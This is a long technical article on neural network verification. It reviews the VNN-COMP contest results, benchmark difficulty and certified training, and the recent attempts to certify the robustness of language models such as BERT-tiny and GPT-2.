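Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, another organiser, entered SuperSimple as a baseline. It first runs an attack, then computes bounds with CROWN and, if those are too weak, with alpha-CROWN. It never splits a problem into cases, and it ran on a machine without a graphics card. Kaulen wanted to see how much a non-expert could verify with modest resources, and which benchmarks had become too easy to distinguish the better programs from the rest.

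SuperSimple settled 1,551 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 46%, and finished ninth. The table compares its answers with alpha-beta-CROWN's on eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Proofs: SuperSimple | Proofs: alpha-beta-CROWN | Counterexamples: SuperSimple | Counterexamples: alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 161 | 418 | 662 | 662 |
| Malware | 120 | 121 | 29 | 29 |
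| CORA's image classifiers | 21 | 25 | 126 | 127 |
| Distribution shift | 53 | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 | 38 | 47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 127 | 33 | 33 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0 | 139 | 35 | 38 |
| Certified training | 0 | 27 | 11 | 11 |

Standard attacks find nearly all the counterexamples on these benchmarks. Over the whole regular track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, about 85% as many as the winner, but produced only 27% as many proofs. More than half of the instances it settled came from one benchmark, on sentence classification.

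The malware benchmark no longer separates good verifiers from a basic one. CORA's image classifiers hardly do either, because no program could settle most of the instances that SuperSimple missed. SuperSimple settled 147 of the 180 instances, the best programs settled 152, and nobody settled the other 28 within the short time limit. By contrast, SuperSimple proved nothing on the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks, whose designers had removed the images that plain CROWN could prove. Branch and bound supplied more than a hundred proofs on each.

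Alpha-beta-CROWN settled every instance of 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks. Seven programs settled every instance of an aircraft maintenance benchmark from Collins Aerospace, and nine did so on LinearizeNN, which is built around a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft.

Verifiers have become much faster on ACAS Xu, the oldest problem. The first 45 instances in the 2026 results appear to test property 1 on each of the 45 networks. In 2017, Reluplex took 4.6 days in total to prove 41 of these and timed out on the other four. PyRAT proved each of the 45 in under three seconds, not counting startup, and Vibecheck needed at most about five and a half seconds for each. Faster hardware explains some of the speedup, but most of it must come from better bounds and from splitting the five inputs.

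One answer to easy benchmarks is to make old problems harder. ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, rewrites a network into an equivalent one that has more unstable neurons. If a ReLU's input $z$ always lies between 0.1 and 1.3, the neuron is stable and simply outputs $z$. But

$$z = 0.7 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 0.7) - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.7 - z),$$

and both ReLUs on the right are unstable. A rewriting of this kind computes exactly the same function and gives a verifier two neurons to split where it had none. The 2026 benchmark applied ReluSplitter to instances from ACAS Xu and older image benchmarks. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all 120 instances, and PyRAT settled 94.

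Kaulen instead built his new certified training benchmark from problems that were already hard. He ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. He then chose ten images per classifier, including three that had timed out and three that had taken more than 100 seconds. In the contest, no program settled more than 38 of the 60 instances. Ladner and colleagues also propose benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year, which the scores can't do.

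### VNN-LIB 2.0

Many older benchmarks check whether one network behaves well near one input, partly because the contest's property format made other properties awkward to express. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues argue that the field has put efficient algorithms and tools first and given too little attention to programming language support. Ladner and colleagues cite the paper when discussing the limits of VNN-LIB 1.0.

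Benchmark designers had worked around these limits by changing the networks. LinearizeNN requires a controller's output to stay close to a linear function of its input. VNN-LIB 1.0 couldn't express a relation between inputs and outputs, so the designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output, followed by another linear layer. On the two-input network, checking $f \ge 2 - x_1$ this way would mean adding an output $f + x_1$ and requiring it to be at least 2. The designers of the power grid benchmark had to build the sines and cosines of the physics into their networks because the format had no trigonometric functions.

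Version 2.0 handles data types and nonlinear operations, and its developers supplied parsers for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml. It also makes two new kinds of question easy to state. One is whether two networks always give nearly the same answer, for example before and after someone compresses a network to save memory:

$$|N_1(x) - N_2(x)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

The other compares two runs of the same network. A network is monotonic in one input if raising that input never lowers the output:

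$$N(x') \ge N(x) \quad \text{whenever } x'_j \ge x_j \text{ and the other inputs are equal.}$$

Checking monotonicity on the two-input network means running it twice, which gives four unstable ReLUs and up to 16 cases instead of four. Bounding the two runs or networks separately also ignores how their outputs are related. The difference between two identical copies of the network $f$ is always 0, but the zonotope above puts each copy's output between 0 and 4, so those ranges alone allow any difference from −4 to 4. Subtracting the two zonotope expressions first cancels the shared part, $2 - e_1$, and narrows the range to −2 to 2. The remaining slack comes from the four ReLU bands, and a verifier has to split to remove it. PyRAT's developers credit this kind of relational zonotope for the tool's ability to handle the new properties.

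In 2026, all 24 regular benchmarks came in both versions of the format, and four extended benchmarks came only in version 2.0. Two of the extended benchmarks use the ACAS Xu networks. Ladner and colleagues don't describe these two yet, but their names, "isomorphic" and "monotonic", suggest the two questions above.

| Benchmark | Instances | alpha-beta-CROWN | PyRAT | Vibecheck | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
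| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 50 | 46 hold, 4 violated | 40 hold | 34 hold, 4 violated | 28 hold, 4 violated |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 50 | 50 violated | 50 violated | 50 violated | 47 violated |

The isomorphic benchmark tested whether programs could prove properties, and it separated them well. Vibecheck lost most of its extended-track points there. The monotonic benchmark and a third version 2.0 benchmark, Smart Turn, tested only the search for counterexamples. All 50 properties in the monotonic benchmark fail. On Smart Turn, alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck found 50 counterexamples each, and no other program scored.

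The fourth benchmark, on adaptive cruise control, has 50 instances and produced contradictory results. Alpha-beta-CROWN reported that 34 properties hold, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples. Together, 34 proofs and 17 counterexamples make 51 answers, so at least one instance has both a credited proof and a credited counterexample. No program lost points on the benchmark. The 2026 rules allow this through their tolerance for counterexamples.

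## What seven editions show about size and difficulty

The contest provides little evidence that verifiers could handle larger networks every year after 2022, although Brix and colleagues noted a "significant increase in the diversity, complexity, and scale" of the benchmarks in their report on the 2023 edition.

| Edition | Largest network (parameters) | Largest image network with every pixel free to vary | Instances the winner settled |
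|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 855,600 | 855,600 | no common test |
| 2021 | 42 million | residual networks with up to 14,436 ReLUs, among others | 766 |
| 2022 | 138 million | 31.6 million | 950 |
| 2023 | 138 million | 1.8 million | 721 of about 853 (85%) |
| 2024 | 138 million | 7.4 million | 2,285 of about 2,387 (96%) |
| 2025 | 138 million | 7.4 million | – |
| 2026 | 138 million | 7.4 million | 3,164 of 3,373 (94%) |

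The last column covers only the regular track for 2024 and 2026, and the 2021 count includes some unscored problems. The totals for 2023 and 2024 are estimates based on the benchmarks' sizes in other years.

VGGNet16 has been the largest network for five editions in a row. The third column omits it because the reports disagree on whether the whole image can vary in any of its instances. If it can, the figure in that column should be 138 million for every edition since 2022.

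Excluding VGGNet16, the largest image networks in which every pixel can vary date from 2022, when the alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed residual networks with up to 31.6 million parameters. The team later kept only two of its four CIFAR-100 networks, both of medium size. The organisers count at most 3.8 million parameters in each, fewer than in the largest classifier in MetaRoom, a benchmark on recognising objects indoors while the camera moves slightly. That count may be too low, because the team describes the larger of the two as almost identical to a standard ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters. A network of that size would still be smaller than the largest one from 2022.

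The share of instances settled rose from 85% to 96% between 2023 and 2024, largely because of the sentence classification benchmark, whose networks are tiny. Without that benchmark, alpha-beta-CROWN's share in 2026 is 91% instead of 94%.

### The same benchmarks three years apart

Comparing results on the same benchmark is a better test of progress. All ten benchmarks that counted in 2023 were still in the regular track in 2026, and alpha-beta-CROWN ran on the same type of machine both times, with an A10G graphics card.

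| Benchmark | Settled in 2023 | Settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 79 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 | 15 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Power grids | 19 of 23 | 68 of 69 |
| ACAS Xu | 185 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 21 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Traffic signs | 42 of 45 | 36 of 45 |
| Four others | 360 of 360 | 360 of 360 |

The overall share rose from 85% to 90%. Most of the gain came from the vision transformers and the power grid networks, which contain operations other than ReLU. That fits the team's work on branching for general nonlinear functions. The four other benchmarks (computer systems, lattice networks, distribution shift and aircraft maintenance) had no room for improvement.

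Some instances differed between 2023 and 2026. The aircraft maintenance benchmark had 27 violated properties in 2023 and 17 in 2026. On VGGNet16, three programs found a counterexample in 2023, while in 2026 alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 properties. Alpha-beta-CROWN's lower count on traffic signs may therefore be due to new images or the stricter rule on counterexamples rather than a worse verifier.

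The 2024 results can also be compared with those of 2026. Judging by the teams' entries and scores in the report by Brix and colleagues, all twelve regular benchmarks of 2024 were also regular in 2026. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 2,285 instances on them in 2024 and 2,294 in 2026. The two counts are nearly equal because there was little left to settle. In 2026 the verifier left only 93 instances on these benchmarks unsettled, 91 of them on three sets of image classifiers.

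For other programs, changes in hardware make progress harder to measure. On the ten 2023 benchmarks, PyRAT settled 416 instances in 2023 and 660 in 2026, but in between it moved from a CPU-only machine to one with a graphics card. The results don't show how much of the gain came from the new hardware and how much from better methods.

### Where the winner failed in 2026

In Ladner and colleagues' results, alpha-beta-CROWN left 209 of the 3,373 regular instances unsettled. If size were the main obstacle, most of these would involve the largest networks. The table lists ten benchmarks by the size of their largest network.

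| Benchmark | Parameters, up to | Inputs that can vary | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 1 pixel to about 150,000 values | 0 of 18 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 68 million | 5 | 1 of 21 |
| Lattice networks | 67 million | 2 | 0 of 32 |
| Computer systems | 37 million | 1 to 308 | 0 of 194 |
| MetaRoom | 7.4 million | 5,376 | 1 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.8 million | 3,072 | 40 of 200 |
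| Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 23 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 9 of 45 |
| CORA's image classifiers | 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 28 of 180 |
| ViT | 76,000 | 3,072 | 77 of 200 |

The four benchmarks with networks of more than 10 million parameters account for a single miss. The two vision transformers, each with fewer than 80,000 parameters, account for 77, more than a third of the total. (ACT claimed to have proved all 200 transformer instances, but nobody has confirmed this.)

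Some large parameter counts also overstate how much a verifier has to handle. A two-level lattice network computes several separate paths and combines them at the end. James Ferlez, who proposed the benchmark of these networks, stacked the paths into ordinary fully connected layers so that more programs could read the networks. This filled the weight matrices with zeros, which count as parameters but don't affect the output.

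The remaining 30 misses came from certified training (22), YOLO (6), power grids (1) and SoundnessBench (1). The size of the YOLO network is uncertain. The organisers' overview lists it with 22,000 to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 inputs, which nearly repeats the row for the computer systems benchmark. The YOLO row can't be right, because the network takes colour images of 52 by 52 pixels, which is 8,112 input values.

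The number of inputs that can vary separates the hard benchmarks from the easy ones much better than the number of parameters does:

| Inputs that can vary | Benchmarks | Instances | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 402 | 10 | 1,834 | 1,832 (99.9%) |
| 784 or more | 11 | 1,285 | 1,078 (83.9%) |
| Mixed or unclear | 3 | 254 | 254 (100%) |

The three unclear cases are ReluSplitter, which combines several older benchmarks, and two whose listed dimensions appear to include fixed inputs. For example, the overview lists 792 inputs for the distribution shift network, which are probably the 784 fixed pixels of an image plus 8 numbers that control how the image shears.

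Input dimension alone cannot explain how difficult a benchmark is. The malware classifiers have about 4,000 inputs, but alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 150 of their instances. The MetaRoom classifiers have more free inputs than the transformers, but their properties cover camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, so each pixel can change only slightly.

### How free inputs and epsilon create unstable neurons

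A rough calculation shows why the number of free inputs and the size of the permitted change matter together. Take a neuron that adds up $d$ input values of typical size 1, each multiplied by a weight of $+w$ or $-w$ chosen at random. Positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the sum is typically about $w\sqrt{d}$. An adversary who may change every value by $\epsilon$ can choose each change so that all of them push the sum the same way, which moves it by up to $\epsilon w d$. Relative to the typical sum, the adversary's reach is

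$$\frac{\epsilon w d}{w\sqrt{d}} = \epsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

The neuron is unstable if its sum is closer to zero than the adversary can move it. If the sums follow a normal distribution, the share of unstable neurons is the probability that a standard normal number lies between $-\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ and $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$:

| Inputs to the neuron | $\epsilon = 1/255$ | $\epsilon = 2/255$ | $\epsilon = 8/255$ |
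|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 5.6% |
| 27 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 13% |
| 3,072 | 17% | 34% | 92% |

The middle row corresponds to a convolutional neuron whose input is a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, and the bottom row to a fully connected neuron whose input is a whole CIFAR-10 image. This helps explain why CORA's image classifiers are hard although each has only seven layers of 250 neurons. Their first layer is fully connected, so every neuron in it takes every pixel as input.

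The model is crude. Trained weights are not random, and pixel values are often smaller than 1, which makes the same $\epsilon$ larger relative to the input. The model also covers only the first layer. Later neurons in a convolutional network depend on larger and larger parts of the image, so they move closer to the bottom row.

ACAS Xu doesn't fit the top row either, because its properties allow wide ranges of distance and angle, which make many neurons unstable. It is easier to verify because a verifier can split the network's five inputs instead of its neurons.

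### Depth, and functions that jump

Depth adds difficulty because each layer's bounds depend on the bounds of the layers before it. The gap between a ReLU and its linear upper bound grows in proportion to the range of its input, so overestimating that range widens the gap, which then widens the ranges in the next layer.

A network that does nothing illustrates this. Let $h_0 = x$ with $x$ between −1 and 1, and let each layer compute

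$$h_{k+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_k) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-h_k).$$

This equals $h_k$, so the output of every layer stays between −1 and 1. CROWN's standard rule gives both ReLUs a lower line of slope 1, because their ranges are symmetric. To bound $h_1$ from above, it uses the upper line $\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12$ for the first ReLU and the lower line $-x$ for the second:

$$h_1 \le \tfrac12 x + \tfrac12 + x = 1.5x + 0.5,$$

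which reaches 2. The range of $h_1$ is then −2 to 2 instead of −1 to 1. The same calculation gives −4 to 4 for the second layer and doubles the range at every layer after that. After ten layers the bound is 1,024.

Tuning the slopes, as alpha-CROWN does, fixes this example. With slope 0 for the lower lines, the first bound becomes $\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12$, which is at most 1, and the ranges stay exact at any depth. Interval arithmetic is also exact here. In networks that mix many neurons in each layer, tuning recovers only part of the lost precision, and the verifier has to recover the rest by splitting.

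Some activation functions are hard to bound even over a narrow range. The traffic sign networks use the sign function, which outputs −1 for negative numbers and +1 for positive ones. If a neuron's input lies between −0.01 and 0.01, a ReLU's upper line is at most 0.005 too high, but a sound enclosure of the sign function must include both −1 and +1, a gap of 2. Narrowing the range doesn't help until it no longer contains zero.

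No program proved a traffic sign property in 2023 or 2026. In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN found counterexamples showing that 36 of the 45 properties are false, but the other nine remain unresolved. The networks' weights are almost all +1 or −1. Designers usually choose such weights to save memory and computation on small devices, so a network that needs little memory and computation to run can be very difficult to verify.

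### Trading accuracy for proofs

The training method can matter more than any of the factors above. Certified training changes the network so that a verifier's bounds are tighter on it. The six classifiers in the 2026 certified training benchmark use a method called MTL-IBP, which minimises a mixture of two losses:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{bound}}.$$

A loss measures how badly the network classifies a training image. $L_{\text{attack}}$ uses the scores at a bad input that an adversarial attack finds near the image. It tends to be too low, since an attack can miss the worst input. $L_{\text{bound}}$ uses the lowest possible score of the correct class and the highest possible score of every other class, computed with interval arithmetic. It is too high, because those worst scores may never occur together. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance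 between the two losses.

The cost in accuracy comes from this pessimism. Take the two-input network from the earlier sections and multiply both ReLUs by a weight $s$ that training can change:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3 - s\left[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)\right].$$

With both inputs between −1 and 1, the true minimum is $3 - 2s$, so $f$ stays positive for any $s$ below 1.5. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of $3 - 4s$, which is positive only for $s$ below 0.75. Training on the interval bound therefore pushes $s$ below 0.75 even if the data would fit better with $s = 1$, where the property also holds. The network becomes easier to verify, but it can respond to its inputs only half as strongly as the property allows.

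Konstantin Kaulen trained the six classifiers with CTRAIN, a software library for certified training, and ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column shows the highest robust accuracy each network could have, counting every timeout as a proof.

| Images and $\epsilon$ | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out | Robust at most |
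|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

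Good CIFAR-10 classifiers without any robustness training exceed 95% accuracy. Making a classifier provably robust at 8/255 lowers its accuracy by nearly 40 percentage points, and the proofs still cover only about a third of the images.

On CIFAR-10, the larger $\epsilon$ led to fewer timeouts. Each network was trained for its own $\epsilon$, and training at 8/255 probably has to rely more on the interval bound, which leaves a less accurate network that is easier to decide. This is consistent with the calculation on unstable neurons, which compares different values of $\epsilon$ on the same network.

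The first two rows show how timeouts can obscure a comparison. The wide network is more accurate on ordinary images, but alpha-beta-CROWN proved it robust on almost six percentage points fewer of them. Its true robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%, and the narrower network's is between 66.04% and 72.62%. These ranges overlap, so running the verifier for up to 1,000 seconds per image does not determine which network is more robust.

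Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 (4.99%) timed out, using about 830 hours of running time. Kaulen argues that better certified training has limited practical value if verifying the resulting guarantees takes too much computation. However, for three of the six networks, the timeouts leave robust accuracy uncertain by less than three percentage points.

### What the choice of instances does to the scores

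Kaulen's data also show how much the choice of instances affects a contest result. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 95% of all the tasks on these networks but only 38 (63%) of the 60 that Kaulen selected for the contest. The contest allowed an average of 360 seconds per instance instead of 1,000, but the main difference is that Kaulen deliberately included hard tasks. In his earlier run, 18 of the 60 had timed out.

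Other designers made their own choices:

- For CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the alpha-beta-CROWN team removed images that plain CROWN could prove robust and kept some with known counterexamples, about 18% of the CIFAR-100 instances.
- For the power grids, the designers adjusted the size of the input changes and the violation threshold until a simple attack failed.
- For the lattice networks, Ferlez drew thresholds and inequality directions at random, in a way that favours properties with counterexamples.

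The share of instances solved therefore isn't a measure of the share of real problems that verifiers can solve. But without filtering, easy instances would take up much of a benchmark, and the results wouldn't distinguish good verifiers from basic ones.

Designers also adapt the networks. The YOLO benchmark replaces the main part of the YOLOv2 object detector with a much smaller network. Its property requires only that at least one predicted box still identifies the object, not that every box stays in place. The database index in the computer systems benchmark originally used a tree of small networks, with one network choosing the next. Few verifiers can handle that kind of switch, so the designers replaced the tree with a single network that has more parameters.

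Whether the winner benefits from supplying benchmarks is a fair concern, since the alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed at least seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026. These were ViT, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, YOLO, SoundnessBench, the Lyapunov benchmark and computer systems. But they were also the ones on which its verifier did worst:

| Regular benchmarks in 2026 | Instances | Missed by alpha-beta-CROWN |
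|---|---|---|
| Seven proposed by its team | 1,006 | 147 (14.6%) |
| The other 17 | 2,367 | 62 (2.6%) |

The team evidently did not choose problems that its verifier could already solve. The team may still have an advantage, because its benchmarks use operations that its verifier supports, and a program that can't read a network gets no points for it. One research group also sets most of the hard image problems, which matters more for the question of size. If that group stops proposing larger networks, the contest may appear to stall even if verifiers are improving.

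The participants' votes and the retirement of old benchmarks add to the problem. The 2022 benchmark on finding cars in photographs no longer counted towards the score in 2023, although the best verifier had proved only 39 of its 72 instances. Networks from older benchmarks remain in use partly through ReluSplitter, which makes them harder to verify. In 2023, Brix and colleagues suggested scored benchmarks for tracking progress, but three years later the organisers still listed them as an idea for future contests.

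### Tuning, and studies outside the contest

The contest also measures how well teams configure their programs. Teams choose their settings before the organisers publish the final test instances, but they know which networks will appear. NNV's developers used the same approach on all benchmarks in 2023 but, according to Kaulen and colleagues, were adapting it to each one by 2025. NeuralSAT, which runs without tuning, settled 2,637 regular instances in 2026, 83% as many as alpha-beta-CROWN. The two programs also use different methods, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from tuning.

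A tuned result is reasonable evidence of what an expert could verify, but someone who downloads a verifier for a new network may do much worse. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (2024), Matthias König, Annelot Bosman, Holger Hoos and Jan van Rijn took a practitioner's point of view and ran several verifiers on 79 networks without letting developers adapt them to the benchmarks. No single verifier was best on all the problems, and different verifiers often solved different instances, so running a combination could settle more than any one alone.

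This differs from the contest results, where alpha-beta-CROWN has won every year since 2021. The two findings are compatible because a program can have the highest total and still fail on instances that others solve. On Tiny ImageNet in 2026, for example, Vibecheck solved one more instance than alpha-beta-CROWN. The study also predates the latest versions of the verifiers, so it is weak evidence about how they compare now.

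Configuring alpha-beta-CROWN has become a research problem. Kaulen and Hoos published *Automated Algorithm Configuration of α,β-CROWN* in 2026. Kaulen entered SuperSimple partly because modern verifiers are complex to set up, and he cites the paper when he describes that complexity.

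## 2020 to 2026: attempts to verify language models

No edition of the contest has included a frontier model. The benchmark closest to language is safeNLP, the sentence classification set whose tiny networks inflated the counts from 2024 on. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters assigns the embedding a class. The contest verifies only the classifier.

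In the 2026 results of Ladner and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances, but it is hard to tell what the answers mean for actual sentences. A proof covers a set of embeddings, not the language model that computes them, so the embedding of a reworded sentence may be outside the set. A counterexample is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any sentence. Researchers who work on complete language models face the same difficulty.

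### Boxes that contain a single prompt

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 of them. A pixel's value can be changed slightly, but there is no token slightly different from "cat". The model's first step is to look up a vector for each token in a table. Verifiers usually avoid the problem by starting after this step and letting every number in the vectors change by up to $\epsilon$, as if it were a pixel.

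In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich (not the team behind CROWN) checked what such a box contains. For BERT-tiny, a language model with 4.4 million parameters, they compared each token's vector with its nearest neighbour in the table. The closest pair differs by 0.030 in at least one coordinate, and the median distance to the nearest neighbour is 0.106. Their main results on ready-made language models use an $\epsilon$ between 0.0005 and 0.002.

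On BERT-tiny, the box contains exactly one real prompt, the original. The proof therefore doesn't cover anything else a user might type, and for the original prompt a single run of the model is enough. The proof is useful against an attacker who can alter the vectors directly, which requires access to the model's internals. Zhang, Huang and colleagues describe this as the standard set-up in earlier work on transformers too.

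A set that includes rewordings has to be much bigger. The same group built one around five paraphrases of a sentence, and it extended up to 3,500 times as far as the small box. Almost all of its points still don't correspond to any sentence, so a verifier may report a violation at one of them even when every real sentence in the set satisfies the property being checked.

Running the model on every sentence is practical only for small sets. If five words in a prompt have four options each, counting the original, there are 1,024 versions, and running the model on all of them is easier than using a verifier. With thirty such words there are about $10^{18}$ versions. For prompts of eight arbitrary GPT-2 tokens there are $50{,}257^8$, or about $4 \times 10^{37}$. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that any sound method that only queries the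 model needs, in the worst case, as many queries as there are inputs. They conclude that a proof about all texts is feasible only if the set has a compact description, such as a grammar, that the verifier can reason about.

### From small classifiers to GPT-2

Zhouxing Shi, Huan Zhang and others published *Robustness Verification for Transformers* in 2020, and Gregory Bonaert and others published *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* in 2021. Both groups put boxes around embeddings and used linear bounds for the products of queries and keys in attention. In 2025 Tobias Ladner, Ahmed Rayen Mhadhbi and Matthias Althoff tried polynomial zonotopes, which add products of noise terms to the zonotopes that PyRAT uses. Their largest classifiers had ten transformer blocks and far fewer than a million parameters.

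Zhang, Huang and colleagues also use polynomial zonotopes, because these represent a product of a query and a key exactly. An attention score is a sum of many such products, and parts of them cancel. For example, if a score is $xy - 0.9\,xy$, with $x$ and $y$ between −1 and 1, it equals $0.1\,xy$ and never exceeds 0.1. A method that bounds each product separately gets an upper bound of $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$. A GPT-2 attention head adds up 64 products per score, so the loss of precision can be large.

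They also use the fact that a head's attention weights add up to 1. Suppose a head attends to three tokens, and the verifier has bounded the first token's weight between 0.4 and 0.8, the second's between 0.1 and 0.4, and the third's between 0.05 and 0.1. These bounds alone allow the first and second weights to both be 0.4. But the second and third weights add up to at most 0.5, so the first is at least 0.5 and always larger than the second.

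Their main property requires that the token to which a single head gives the most attention stay the same for every input in the box. This is useful for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained model do, where researchers usually inspect a head on individual prompts. The group tested this property on prompts of eight tokens and let all of them vary, which for GPT-2 gives 6,144 free values, twice as many as for the image classifiers on CIFAR-10.

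The table shows the share of cases in which the method certified the property. The fourth column gives the share in which an attack found no failure, which is the most that any sound method could certify.

| Model and layer | $\epsilon$ | Certified | No failure found | Interval arithmetic | CROWN | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 3.8% | 51.2% | 0.7 |
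| GPT-2, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 52.3% | 43.5% | 5 |
| GPT-2, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 26.9% | 0.2% | 22 |
| GPT-2, third layer | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% | 21.9% | 4.2% | – |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 10.7% | 0.8% | 2,700 |

GPT-2 has 124 million parameters in twelve layers, and GPT-2 medium has 355 million in twenty-four. The samples are small, with five prompts for GPT-2's first two layers, three for GPT-2 medium and one for GPT-2's third layer. The time of 22 seconds is also doubtful, since the same paper elsewhere gives about 220 seconds for that layer. The CROWN column comes from a plain version without tuned slopes or splitting, so it doesn't show what the contest's winner could do. Even so, the drop from 70% to 27% within three layers is steep, and only part of it is due to the heads themselves becoming easier to attack.

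Zhang, Huang and colleagues tried to certify two heads in GPT-2's first layer that earlier research had identified as attending to a repeated word. On 60 prompts with a repeated name, they certified one head on all 60 at $\epsilon = 0.0005$ and the other on only one prompt. The second head was already the weaker detector, attending to the repeated name on only 36 of the 60 unchanged prompts. Failing to certify a head also doesn't prove that it is fragile, because the bounds may be too loose.

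### Certificates that rest on samples

The method computes bounds for the first layer by formula. For each later layer, it replaces everything before that layer with a linear approximation at the original prompt. To allow for the error of this approximation, it measures how much the model's slopes change at 30 nearby points, takes the largest change and adds a safety margin. The true error may be larger at a point it did not sample, so these certificates are strong evidence rather than proofs, although the paper presents them as sound.

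The group defends the estimate by comparing it with a rigorous bound, which multiplies the largest possible stretching factors of the layers. On a toy transformer with four layers, the factors for the first three are 20.3, 9.4 and 11.6. With 32 input values and $\epsilon = 0.005$, the error before the fourth layer is at most about

$$2 \times (20.3 \times 9.4 \times 11.6) \times 0.005 \times \sqrt{32} \approx 125.$$

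The sampled estimate is 0.061, some 2,000 times smaller than the valid upper limit. Zhang, Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the estimate is safe, but a number below a valid upper limit can still be below the true error. The comparison does show how large a limit can become when it has to be guaranteed. The product grows with every layer, and if each of GPT-2's twelve layers contributed a factor of 10, it would reach a trillion.

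The group's certificates that a head keeps at least a given share of its attention on a chosen token give a more direct reason for doubt. For GPT-2's first layer at $\epsilon = 0.005$, the method certified 85.4% of 480 cases, but only 44.8% withstood the attack. If both percentages measure the same property, the attack refuted at least 195 certified cases. The paper attributes the gap to attacks that disrupt attention in certified cases, which means that these certificates are unsound. The results on the most-attended token in the table above don't have this problem.

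### A next-token check on all of GPT-2

The same group applied the method to the whole of GPT-2, from the vectors of the prompt to the prediction of the next token. The property is that the most likely next token stays the same for every input in the box. They tested 50 prompts at each of three sizes of $\epsilon$, at about 22 seconds per prompt:

| $\epsilon$ | Certified | No failure found |
|---|---|---|
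| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

GPT-2 is too large to linearise for all 50,257 possible next tokens, so the method does this only for the 20 most likely. For the rest, it estimates from 20 samples how far the model's final vector can move, then doubles the result. An earlier version multiplied the estimate by 1.5 and certified two predictions that an attack then changed. The group raised the factor to 2 and found no further failures. But they chose the factor using the same attacks that they then tested it on, so the result is only weak evidence that the method is reliable for models or prompts outside the sample.

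In principle, a verifier can certify a longer answer one token at a time. If the model always picks the likeliest token, and that token is the same throughout the box, then the second step starts from the same perturbed prompt plus one known token, and the verifier can repeat the check. An answer of 100 tokens takes 100 checks, or about 37 minutes. If each check had a 92% chance of success, independent of the others, all 100 would succeed about once in 4,000 attempts. Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, and then the verifier has to follow every continuation that might occur.

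The paper also tests alpha-CROWN, the tuned bounds from the contest's winning verifier, on BERT-tiny with a film-review classifier on top. Running it required rewriting the softmax and replacing the GELU activation with a similar function, which lowered the model's accuracy on the test sentences from 100% to 90%. Alpha-CROWN verified eight or nine of ten sentences, depending on $\epsilon$, in about 11 seconds each. It ran on a single processor without tuning or branching, so a more thorough attempt would probably do better.

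Apart from rounding, alpha-CROWN's bounds are rigorous, which makes this the strictest result on a complete language model in the paper. The verifier handled only about half a million of BERT-tiny's 4.4 million parameters, because the box starts after the embedding table, which holds the other 3.9 million (30,522 tokens with 128 numbers each).

### Verifying the networks that explain a model

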